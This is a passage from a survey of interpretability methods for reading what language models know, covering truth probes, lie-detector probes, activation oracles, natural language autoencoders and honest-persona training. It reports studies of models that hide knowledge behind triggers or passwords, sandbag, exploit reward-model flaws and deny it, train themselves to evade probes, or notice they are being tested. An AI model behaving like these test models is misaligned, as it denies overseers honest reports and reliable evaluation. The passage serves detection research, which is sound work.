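The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when at least one of them is close to 0, so it discourages uncertain answers. If a probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, the first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. A probe that always gives 0.5 and 0.5 is consistent, so its first term is 0, but its second term is 0.5² = 0.25, which gives it a worse total.

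Swapping the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.9 also gives a loss of 0.05. CCS can therefore find a direction that separates true statements from false ones without identifying which side is true. Burns and colleagues measured accuracy under both assignments and reported the higher figure. They also described how statements joined by "and" could in principle be used to identify the true side without labels.

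They tested CCS on ten datasets covering subjects such as film reviews, news topics and common sense. Averaged across five models, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. They also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to try to make the models give more wrong answers. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS's accuracy on that model stayed about the same, at 83.8%. This was encouraging evidence that a model's knowledge can be read separately from its answers.

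Later work has found problems with CCS. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, ran it on Llama 2-7b from 30 random starting points for each of nine datasets. Its accuracy averaged 99% on statements about cities, but only 54% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. On some datasets, the result depended heavily on the starting point. They also found that the second term not only rules out the undecided probe but also pushes the search towards directions in which the activations vary a great deal. Without this term, accuracy on Amazon reviews fell from 93% to 67%, and blocking the undecided solution in other ways recovered little of the lost accuracy. Schouten and Bloem replaced both terms with a single requirement, that the inconsistency along a direction be small relative to the total variation along it. This version has an exact solution,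 so the starting point no longer matters, and it is about as accurate as CCS.

Other label-free methods have outperformed CCS. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a method called ICM was 90.9% accurate on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, while CCS reached 63% at its best layer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ICM reached 77% and CCS reached 67%.

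CCS assumes that truth is the most prominent difference left between the "Yes" and "No" versions once the effect of those words is removed. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that something else may be more prominent. The consistency requirement cannot rule this out, because features other than knowledge can satisfy it too, as *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves.

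### What models know but do not say

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested probes more directly on knowledge missing from a model's answers. It asked three models about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a given book, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. It then paired right answers with wrong ones and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranked the right answer higher. For example, if the only right answer outranks three of four wrong ones, the score is 0.75.

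A linear probe scored 40% higher on average, in relative terms, than the best of the methods that used only the models' outputs, which included asking the model whether an answer was true. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Training may explain part of the gap, since the probe learned from about 2,000 labelled questions and the output-based methods did not.

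Probes do less well when a model says something false to please its user. Ying and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a note from a supposed expert who preferred a different answer. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements barely detected when the model gave in, with an AUC of about 0.55. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. Part of the problem seems to come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Similar probes reached 0.74 on the model before that training and 0.62 after it. Including examples of this behaviour in the probes' training set solved the problem, but that requires knowing in advance what kind of lie to look for.

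The most recent evidence comes from *Telling FIBS* (2026), which trained probes to detect deception and sabotage in nine open models, including Kimi K3 and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. One test established what a model believed about exam questions and then pressed it to change its answer. In Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, a probe detected the resulting deception almost perfectly, but so did asking the model to report on itself. The probe was clearly better only in some other models, such as the smallest Qwen3.5.

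The same work suggests that linear probes may not always be enough. On most of the larger models, all four probe designs detected sabotage about equally well. But on Kimi K3, a group of linear probes scored 0.89, while two more elaborate designs scored 0.98.

### A lie detector test for models

In 1959 the psychologist David Lykken described a way to find out whether a suspect knows something about a crime without a confession. The examiner mentions a true detail, such as the weapon, among several plausible alternatives. Someone who knows the detail should react to it more strongly than to the others, whatever they say aloud. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts this procedure to model activations under the name Probe of Internal Recognition (PIR).

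PIR shows a model a multiple-choice question and records the activation at the last token of each option. To find a direction, it uses questions that the model is known to answer correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each of these questions, it subtracts the average activation of the wrong options from that of the right one, and then averages the results:

w = average over known questions of (x_right − average of x_wrong).

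For example, if the right option is at (3, 1) and the wrong ones are at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 2), the wrong options average (0, 1) and the question contributes the difference, (3, 0). On a new question, PIR scores each option by its dot product with w and picks the highest.

This is a difference of means taken within each question, so anything all the options share, such as the subject, cancels out. The method assumes that a model's activations distinguish the right option along the same direction whether the model then gives that answer or hides it.

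Dingeto told eight models from five families to give wrong answers to questions they knew the answers to. PIR identified the correct option with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.25 for guessing. On questions the models did not know the answers to, its accuracy was only 0.28 to 0.40. The signal was strongest in the middle layers and weakened towards the final ones. In Gemma-2-9b, it appeared only in the middle layers.

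In tests of this kind with only two options, a probe can score well without detecting the truth, by detecting which answer a lying model is about to give and choosing the other. Such a probe scored 0.985, but fell to chance when Dingeto trained it on honest answers and tested it on dishonest ones. PIR passed the same test.

Dingeto then used steering to test whether the direction affects the model's behavior. When he added it at the tokens of a wrong option, Gemma-2-9b chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. Adding the direction that promotes the option's letter had no effect. The first direction therefore has some influence on the answer, but usually not enough to make the model choose the steered option. Dingeto did not establish that the model needs this direction to answer correctly.

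#### Hidden and erased knowledge

A model that gives a wrong answer may be hiding what it knows, or it may not know the answer. The difference matters to developers who try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model (unlearning) and want to check that it worked.

PIR still worked on models trained to hide knowledge. It scored 0.85 on a model that Dingeto trained to answer wrongly unless a trigger was present, and 0.93 on another team's model that needed a password. It mostly failed after unlearning. RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal representation of the chosen material, reduced the score on Gemma-2-9b from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for questions whose answers the model had never known. On Zephyr-7b, the score fell only partway, from 0.91 to between 0.46 and 0.51.

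"Erased" here means that no prompt, password or trigger brings the knowledge back, though a little further training sometimes does. A low score therefore can't guarantee that the knowledge has left the weights. It also can't distinguish removed knowledge from knowledge the model never had.

#### Comparison with black-box detectors

Dingeto detects hiding by comparing the score of PIR's top-scoring option with the score of the option the model chose. A large gap suggests that the model knows a better answer than the one it gave. The black-box detectors use clues such as the model's confidence in its answer. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing hidden answers from genuine ignorance.

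| Model | Internal | Black-box | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to hide answers without a trigger | 0.72 | 0.65 | not reported |
| Locked with a password | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Blocked by "circuit-breaking", a safety method | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

Probes have a modest advantage over black-box methods, but none on the last model. The password-locked and circuit-broken models tend to give wrong answers with low confidence, which black-box methods can detect. Combining evidence from probes and black-box methods worked best on both of these models.

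Internal access helps more when a model lies confidently. In a separate test, Dingeto compared lies with honest answers to the same questions and sorted the lies by the model's confidence. As confidence rose, the black-box AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.68, while the AUC from reading internals stayed near 0.95. This is the best evidence here for reading internals, but it comes from one model that was following an instruction to lie.

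#### What the method still needs

PIR needs some questions that the model answers correctly, and identifying them requires knowing the right answers, although Dingeto describes the method as needing no labelled collection of truths. Ten such questions were enough for an accuracy of 0.82 on Gemma-2-9b. A version without labels uses the main direction in which each question's options differ. It was almost as good on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, at 0.81 compared with 0.83, but Dingeto still used labels to decide which direction to take.

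The detector in the table also needs a copy of the model from before it was trained to hide or forget things. A developer will usually have one, but an outside auditor may not. PIR also needs a list of possible answers. For open trivia questions, Dingeto built the list from the model's own attempts, and PIR then picked the right answer 71% of the time, compared with 42% by chance. This wouldn't work if the right answer never appeared among the attempts.

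Finally, the model must not have learned to evade the probe. Dingeto trained one version of Gemma-2-9b both to hide its answers and to remove the signal. PIR's accuracy fell to 0.34, about the same as for unknown questions, and more powerful probes at the same tokens also failed. The model still answered 71% of the questions correctly when given the trigger. ARC warned entrants to its contest about this danger.

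## Training a second model to put activations into words

Researchers who build activation verbalizers hope to avoid guessing how a model represents its knowledge. A language model turns activations into words when it answers a question, so a copy of it may be able to learn to describe those activations, even when they encode information in a way that a linear probe would miss.

The earliest versions, Patchscopes and SelfIE (both 2024), involved no training. They take an activation from the middle of a model and insert it into a copy of the model where a word would normally go. For example, a researcher might follow "The official currency of" with an activation that represents Italy and see how the copy continues. The results are often unreliable, because activations from middle layers are quite different from what a model normally receives at its first layer. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt,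 2024) proposed training the copy to handle them.

### Learning from planted answers

Training a verbalizer requires activations paired with correct descriptions, but nobody knows everything that an activation contains. Pan and colleagues got around this by using activations from prompts that contained information they had chosen. They gave Llama-3-8B an instruction, such as to imagine being a pirate, followed by an ordinary question, such as what colour the sky is. They recorded activations from a middle layer, and OpenAI's o1-preview wrote questions and answers about the instruction. For the pirate instruction, a question might be "How will the assistant speak?" and the answer "Like a pirate". The verbalizer received the activations and the question and learned to produce the answer. The dataset had 16,732 examples, covering personas, goals and facts supplied in the prompt.

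The activations recorded over the instruction contain its words, so the verbalizer could have learned just to copy them. To prevent this, Pan and colleagues often gave it only the activations from the question about the sky. These still carry information about the pirate, because each token's activation draws on earlier tokens.

In one test, Llama had a hidden instruction to pretend to be one of 25 scientists. The verbalizer saw only activations from the user's side of the conversation, while GPT-4 read the whole conversation, including Llama's replies. The verbalizer's accuracy in identifying the scientist was 18.7 percentage points higher than GPT-4's. In one conversation, Llama hinted that it was a codebreaker, which fits both Claude Shannon and Alan Turing, and the activations helped to distinguish between them. Accuracy rose from 12% with a 1-billion-parameter Llama to 92% with the 8-billion-parameter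 one.

Another test gave the verbalizer activations from phrases such as "the World Cup winner Italy" and asked for a related fact, such as the country's currency. The verbalizer beat linear probes by an average of 32.2 points across six kinds of fact, although the probes did better on the positions that athletes play. But the verbalizer is itself a language model, so it only has to recognise Italy in the activation and can supply the euro from its own memory. Its score is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of what the other model knows.

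### Activation Oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers on a much broader mixture of tasks, to see whether they would learn to answer any question about any activation. A prompt to one of their oracles gives the layer that the activations came from, a placeholder for each activation, and a question in ordinary words, as in "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the method adds each activation at its placeholder:

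h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|,

where h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, v is the activation under study, and |·| means length. If h has length 5 and v has length 50, v shrinks to a tenth of its size before the addition. This scaling lets the oracle accept activations from different layers, or the difference between two activations, without any adjustment.

The training set had about a million examples. About 64,000 came from LatentQA, and 336,000 were yes-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive or whether a statement is true. The other 600,000 asked the oracle to produce the words just before or just after the place where the activations came from. Any text can supply examples of this last kind without labels. Including this word-prediction task improved most scores even when Karvonen and colleagues fixed the total at 400,000 examples, so variety seems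 to help as well as quantity. Training an oracle for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 took about ten hours on one processor.

The tests were much harder than the training tasks. They used copies of the models, fine-tuned to hold secrets that they did not reveal when asked, and the prompt did not contain the secrets in readable form. The oracles had trained only on activations from the original models. On copies that hint at a secret word without saying it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On copies that follow a coded instruction, it recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. It also did better than earlier white-box methods at identifying which gender a model had learned to assume for its user. A black-box method did better than the oracle on one of these three tasks.

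Karvonen and colleagues also fine-tuned six models to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. They gave the oracle the difference between each fine-tuned model's activations and the original's while both read a harmless request for a joke. An auditing agent (a language model that investigates another model) used the oracle's descriptions to work out what the fine-tuning was about. The agent averaged about 2 out of 5, the same as when it used a method designed for comparing models. A score of 2 means the agent identified the topic but not that the advice was bad. Higher scores may not have been possible, since only one of the six models misbehaved much outside its own topic.

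The oracles did less well on facts about 100 invented people. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on these facts and gave the oracles activations from a sentence containing only a person's name. The oracles then answered questions about details such as the person's favourite food. They were right about 14% of the time on the open models and 35% of the time on Claude Haiku 3.5. An untrained reader was right 5% of the time on the open models. The open models answered such questions correctly more than 80% of the time when asked directly, so asking a model can work much better when it isn't hiding anything.

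The oracles also answer when they are unsure, because they weren't trained to express uncertainty. A tool that is right 21% of the time is useful mainly to auditors who can check each suggestion.

### Natural Language Autoencoders

Nearly all the question-and-answer training for oracles depends on answers that people already have. Natural Language Autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May 2026, do not need these answers. An autoencoder is a pair of networks in which one compresses an input and the other restores it. In an NLA, the compressed form is a passage of English.

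Each step of the main training works as follows:

1. The target model reads some text, and the researchers record one activation, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
2. The verbalizer, which began as a copy of the target model, receives this activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt. It writes a description made up of several short passages.
3. The reconstructor, another copy with the later layers removed, reads only the description and produces an activation.
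4. The training procedure measures the distance between the two activations. It adjusts the reconstructor to reduce that distance, and makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to close matches.

The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because it chooses words one at a time, and a choice of word can't be adjusted smoothly. For the open models, the procedure samples several descriptions of the same activation, scores each by how well the activation can be reconstructed from it, and makes the higher-scoring descriptions more likely.

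Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²),

where h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. In an invented example with two numbers, suppose the average is (0, 0), the original is (0.6, 0.8) and the reconstruction is (0.6, 0.4). The squared error is 0.16, compared with 1 for guessing the average, so the score for this activation is 0.84.

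#### Starting data and readable text

Untrained copies of the target model wrote nonsense when they received activations in place of words, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began with supervised training. They cut off passages at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features that a language model would most likely use to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to write this list from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the list. This "warm start" gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

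The descriptions therefore begin as one model's guesses about what another model's activations might represent. Opus 4.5 sees the text but not the activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt steers it toward particular answers and introduces unknown biases.

A description can get a high reconstruction score without being in English or even making sense. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the score kept rising. The warm start gives the verbalizer a readable style, and a penalty during reinforcement learning discourages it from drifting far from it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the text stays readable because of these two additions rather than the score.

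Even readable descriptions could carry information in a hidden code. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. However, the quality of the writing declined during training, and they think that much more training would probably produce a code eventually.

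#### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs while examining Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for and find faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response untranslated. It is hard to think of a question that would have led them to these examples. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also argue that an unprompted mention is better evidence than the answer to a leading question, because an oracle that is asked about Russian can guess.

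In another case, a user asked the model to do a sum with a code tool that the testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the right answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that rather than the tool's result. A separate method, which traces how internal features affect the output, supported this account.

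Researchers can also use NLAs to steer the target model. They edit a description, reconstruct activations from the original and edited versions, and add the difference to the target model's activations. When they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, in the description of a half-finished couplet, Opus 4.6 changed its rhyme about half the time. This might only show that adding "mouse" to a description makes the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment is harder to explain this way. The user asked for an odd number, but a line in the system prompt rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. Editing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the descriptions made odd answers much more common, although the edit mentioned no particular answer. However, the original tendency to give even numbers was fragile and did not appear through Anthropic's public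 interface.

The descriptions often contain invented details, so Anthropic's researchers read them for recurring themes and look for independent support.

#### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than in real use. In one simulation, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair, but it did not blackmail him. In some runs, its written reasoning did not mention a suspicion that it was being tested, but an NLA description included the words "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

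To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and generated a description for each token. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if a grading model flagged any of the 50 descriptions. Most of the following shares come from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), but the Claude Code figure comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paper.

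| Transcripts | Share with signs of awareness |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code | 4% |
| Real conversations on Claude.ai | under 1% |

The 4% is two transcripts out of 50, both conversations about designing evaluations. The measured rate exceeded 5% on ten of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test.

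Because a single flagged description is enough to count a transcript as aware, the method could produce many false alarms. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, about 5% of transcripts would appear aware by chance. The low rate on real conversations suggests that such errors can't explain the figures for the tests. The method can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it found awareness less often than the model openly expressed it, apparently because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the figures to compare tests, not to estimate how strongly the model suspects it is being tested.

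They also checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards awareness of testing and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered it or left it the same. Šekrst and Geld reply that the measure would change in the same way if the activations only recorded that a prompt looked artificial or was formatted like a benchmark. This objection is somewhat persuasive for SWE-bench, where a description could count as aware for saying that the text fitted the benchmark's format, because recognising a familiar kind of problem is not quite the same as believing that one is being tested.

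#### Auditing agents with and without the tool

The most direct test of usefulness was an auditing game. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on fake documents about an Oxford study of 52 flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these flaws, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. An auditing agent won if it discovered that the model knew its odd habits exploited flaws in reward models.

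When agents had no access to the model's training data, those with NLAs won 12% to 15% of the time, while those without NLAs won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked the model for a recipe, got one that included chocolate, and then found NLA descriptions that linked the chocolate to known biases in reward models.

This is a large relative improvement, but the agents with NLAs still failed more than five times out of six. The choice of layer also mattered, because NLAs trained on a later layer often produced text about particular biases but not about the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. When agents could search only the early training data, which contained the fake documents, searching worked well and NLAs gave no benefit.

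The verbalizer in this game had also begun as a copy of the test model, so its weights contained what the test model had learned from the documents. The verbalizer might therefore have added information that was not in the activation, as with Italy and the euro. This may not matter much if an auditor wants to know what the model has learned, because the knowledge came from the test model either way. It matters more if the auditor wants to know what the model was using when it wrote the recipe.

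NLAs also take a lot of compute, because they write hundreds of tokens about each activation. This rules out describing every token of a long transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried turning their verbalizers into question-answering oracles and found that the extra NLA training helped, but preliminary training that used less compute, in which a model learns to reproduce the words before an activation, was often about as good. The oracles' scores also shifted by up to 10% when the researchers reworded the questions.

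### Training a model to report on itself

Another approach trains the model to report on itself, so that nobody has to extract its activations and pass them to a separate reader. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) added an "honest persona" to a model using a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be switched on and off. The model answers a user with the adapter off, so the persona cannot affect the answer. The researchers then switch the adapter on and insert an instruction to review the answer. The persona writes a review that ends with a verdict of pass or fail.

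The training data came from pairs of prompts. In one example, both prompts asked the model to review a user's essay, but one gave neutral instructions and the other told it to avoid upsetting the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw both sets of instructions and both answers, and wrote a review of what had gone wrong. Dietz and colleagues explain that if the reviews used only what an outsider could see, the persona could most easily learn to imitate an outside reviewer, which would make it an evaluation simulator. Giving Sonnet 4.5 extra information makes this less likely, but the quality of the labels still depends on Sonnet 4.5's judgement.

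Dietz and colleagues tested the method on a Llama-3.3-70B model trained, like the Haiku model in the auditing game, to exploit invented flaws and deny doing so. Half of the answers under review exploited one of the flaws.

| Reviewer | Exploiting answers caught | Clean answers passed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test model, before the method | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
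| The honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

Dietz and colleagues compare the persona's 96% with a baseline near 0%, but these figures measure different things. The untrained test model passed every answer, so its overall accuracy was 50%. Ordinary Llama is a more informative comparison, because it could judge the answers only by how they looked. It scored 24 points lower than the persona, which suggests that the persona used knowledge that the text didn't reveal, and some of the persona's reviews named the fictional Oxford study. The overall score was the same when Dietz and colleagues left examples of similar misbehaviour out of the training data.

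These results aren't directly comparable with the 12% to 15% for agents with NLAs, because the persona judged single answers after being told what to look for, while the agents had to find an unknown cause themselves.

It is also unclear to what extent the persona reads the activations that produced the answer. In the best version, the adapter is on while the model processes the whole conversation again, which changes the activations. Another version leaves the adapter off until the review begins, so the persona uses the original activations. That version's overall accuracy was 84.8% or 87.3%, depending on the training data.

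On Qwen3-14B, the persona was 90.6% accurate on kinds of misbehaviour left out of its training, compared with 81.0% for linear probes. But it was very bad at detecting made-up statistics unless its training included them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a number without representing it as false, which would leave the persona with nothing to report. An automated attacker got the persona in Gemma-3-27b to pass harmful answers after about four attempts on average. Adding a short warning to the review instruction protected the persona in Qwen3-32b for 50 attempts, but did not help Gemma.

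### What the translations assume

Researchers who train a second model to describe activations in words don't have to specify where a fact is represented or what form it takes. They still have to assume that the training makes the descriptions match what the activations contain.

Oracles and honest personas depend on their skill carrying over from activations with known answers to activations whose answers are unknown. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists this among the technical challenges for LatentQA. The results so far are encouraging. Oracles trained on one model found secrets in fine-tuned copies of it, and *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) found that NLAs could recover most such secrets too. But the researchers knew every secret in advance, so they would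 have recognised it when they saw it.

The SmartVault is a harder case because an oracle trained partly on statements that people have labelled true or false, as Karvonen and colleagues' oracles were, could still be an evaluation simulator.

NLAs avoid labels after the warm start, but they depend on a different assumption, that a text good enough to reconstruct an activation also describes it. Šekrst and Geld argue that a text can do the first without the second. A library's shelf mark identifies a book but gives no information about its plot, and a description could similarly identify an activation while being wrong about what it does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, found that descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly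 as confirmation that the round trip from activation to text and back worked, not that the descriptions were good.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* compared two NLAs, one first trained on Claude's normal guesses and the other on deliberately implausible ones. Both eventually reconstructed activations about equally well, but the second NLA's descriptions remained far less plausible. The experiment used a small model and a small dataset, so Anthropic's NLAs may be more reliable, but a high reconstruction score would not be enough to show that they are.

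## Using the known internal structure of a particular domain

A verbal description of an activation is hard to check because nobody has an independent list of what the activation contains. In some domains, however, people already know much of what a model's activations should contain. For example, a model that follows a board game has to keep track of the position, each square can hold only a few things, and the rules limit which positions are possible. Some researchers therefore study how a model represents one such domain, expecting to learn more than they would with a general-purpose method.

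In Othello, for example, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, one playing black and the other white. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The game starts with four discs, and each move adds one and removes none, so there must be 14 after ten moves. If a probe finds only 13 in a model's activations, a researcher can tell without seeing the board that either the probe or the model is wrong.

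Researchers can also use the rules to test an edit to the model's record of the board. If they change one square, the rules determine exactly which moves should become legal or illegal.

A reading can pass these checks and still be wrong, since an incorrect board can have the right number of discs. But the checks catch many errors that would go unnoticed in a reading of "true" or "false", which has only two possible values and few rules that constrain it. The label-free truth probe CCS, for example, could use only the rule about negation.

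### Decoding the board in Othello

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins et al., 2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. The model has eight layers and 512 numbers in each activation, and its 60 tokens are the squares where a player can place a disc. It never saw a board or the rules. After training on 20 million random legal games, its top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

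They then used a simple program to work out the true board after each list of moves, and trained probes to classify every square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares at every layer, while a probe made from a small nonlinear network misclassified only 1.7% at the best layer. The same kind of nonlinear probe misclassified about 26% of squares on an untrained copy of the model, so the probe was not just working out the board from the moves. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

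*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the model represents each square relative to the player whose turn it is, as "mine", "yours" or "empty". Linear probes for these values were up to 99.6% accurate, compared with 75% for linear probes that classified squares as black, white or empty.

An invented example shows why the choice of variable matters. Suppose one number in an activation is 1 if the disc on a certain square belongs to the player whose turn it is, and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Another number is 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. A linear probe can read "mine or yours" directly from the first number. It can't read the disc's colour, because a black disc is at (1, 1) on Black's turns and (−1, −1) on White's, while a white disc is at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and no straight line separates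 the black points from the white ones. Multiplying the two numbers would give the colour, but a linear probe can only take a weighted sum of them.

This probably explains the 75% accuracy as well. A little over half the squares are empty on average, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colours of the rest would be right about three quarters of the time.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that "mine or yours" is the natural variable, because whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are the player's and which are the opponent's. Its linear probes worked even on a one-layer version of the model. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) found further evidence of an internal representation of the board in other language models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5.

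The model represented the board linearly, but the linear probe for colour failed because researchers were looking for the wrong variable. The rules of Othello suggest few alternatives, so researchers could feasibly find the right one. When a probe for truth fails, they have no comparable set of rules to suggest which variable to try next.

### Editing the board

Li and colleagues changed the model's record of the board to test whether the model uses it. They adjusted the activations at the latest move until the probe gave a different value for one square, repeated this at each later layer, and let the model finish its prediction.

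Suppose a row contains one of my discs, then one of yours, then an empty square. I can play on the empty square because this traps your disc. If an edit turns your disc into mine, the move no longer traps anything in that row. The model should then stop predicting the move, unless it traps discs in another direction.

Li and colleagues compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting one error for each illegal move included and one for each legal move left out. The edits reduced the average from 2.68 errors per position to 0.12. The edits also worked on 1,000 boards that could not have appeared in training because no sequence of legal moves can produce them. The average on those boards was 0.06 errors.

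Nanda and colleagues got the same effect more simply, by adding the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the residual stream at each layer. This reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc. Editing the board this way is a more demanding test than steering a model between TRUE and FALSE, because a direction that only made some moves more likely would not produce the right set of legal moves on an impossible board.

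Even so, the model's internal board doesn't explain everything the model does. From about the 30th move, the model sometimes gets all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where it gets the whole board right, and this happens more often as the game goes on. Nanda and colleagues suggest that when few squares are empty, the model can use simpler clues, such as whether the player's discs surround an empty square. Editing the internal board still worked late in the game, with about 0.11 errors per position, so the model seems to have more than one way to find legal moves. An auditor who read the internal board correctly could therefore still be wrong about how the model chose a particular move.

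In these experiments, researchers supplied the list of squares, the values each square could take, a program that correctly labelled millions of examples, and the rules for judging an edit. Much less of this information is available for an open-ended language model. For example, nobody can list every variable in its representation of a user, or write a program that calculates the right value of each one.

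### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Anyone can see a chess board, but not why a strong program chooses one plan over another. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked inside it for concepts that human players already use and found many (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022).

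A search for human concepts can miss other things a program has learned. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different program that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from deeper layers with only 50% to 65%.

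Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, started from AlphaZero's own preferences instead. AlphaZero's network evaluates positions and suggests moves, and a search procedure uses it to explore possible continuations and choose one. Schut and colleagues looked for a direction v in the activations that separates the chosen continuation from a rejected one:

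v · z_t(chosen) ≥ v · z_t(rejected) for every step t,

where z_t is the activation after t moves. Most of the numbers in v should be zero, so that it leaves out irrelevant details. For example, suppose the activations are (3, 1) and then (4, 2) in the chosen continuation, and (1, 0) and then (2, 3) in the rejected one. The first number is higher in the chosen continuation at both steps, so v = (1, 0) qualifies. The second number is higher at the first step but lower at the second, so v = (0, 1) does not. If the chosen plan avoids something, the inequality runs the other way.

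Schut and colleagues compared each chosen continuation with several rejected ones to make accidental matches less likely. They took the starting positions from games in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. This favoured ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training.

#### Filtering the candidates

Many of the directions found this way applied to only one position or represented familiar ideas. The first filter tested whether another program, the student, could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. It trained on some of these positions and was tested on others. Students trained on a concept's positions learned much more than those trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6%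 of the candidates.

The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and found the main directions in which each set of activations varied. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than the same number of directions from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so only 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. A concept that passes this filter can still be familiar to strong players, because they may understand ideas that rarely appear in their games.

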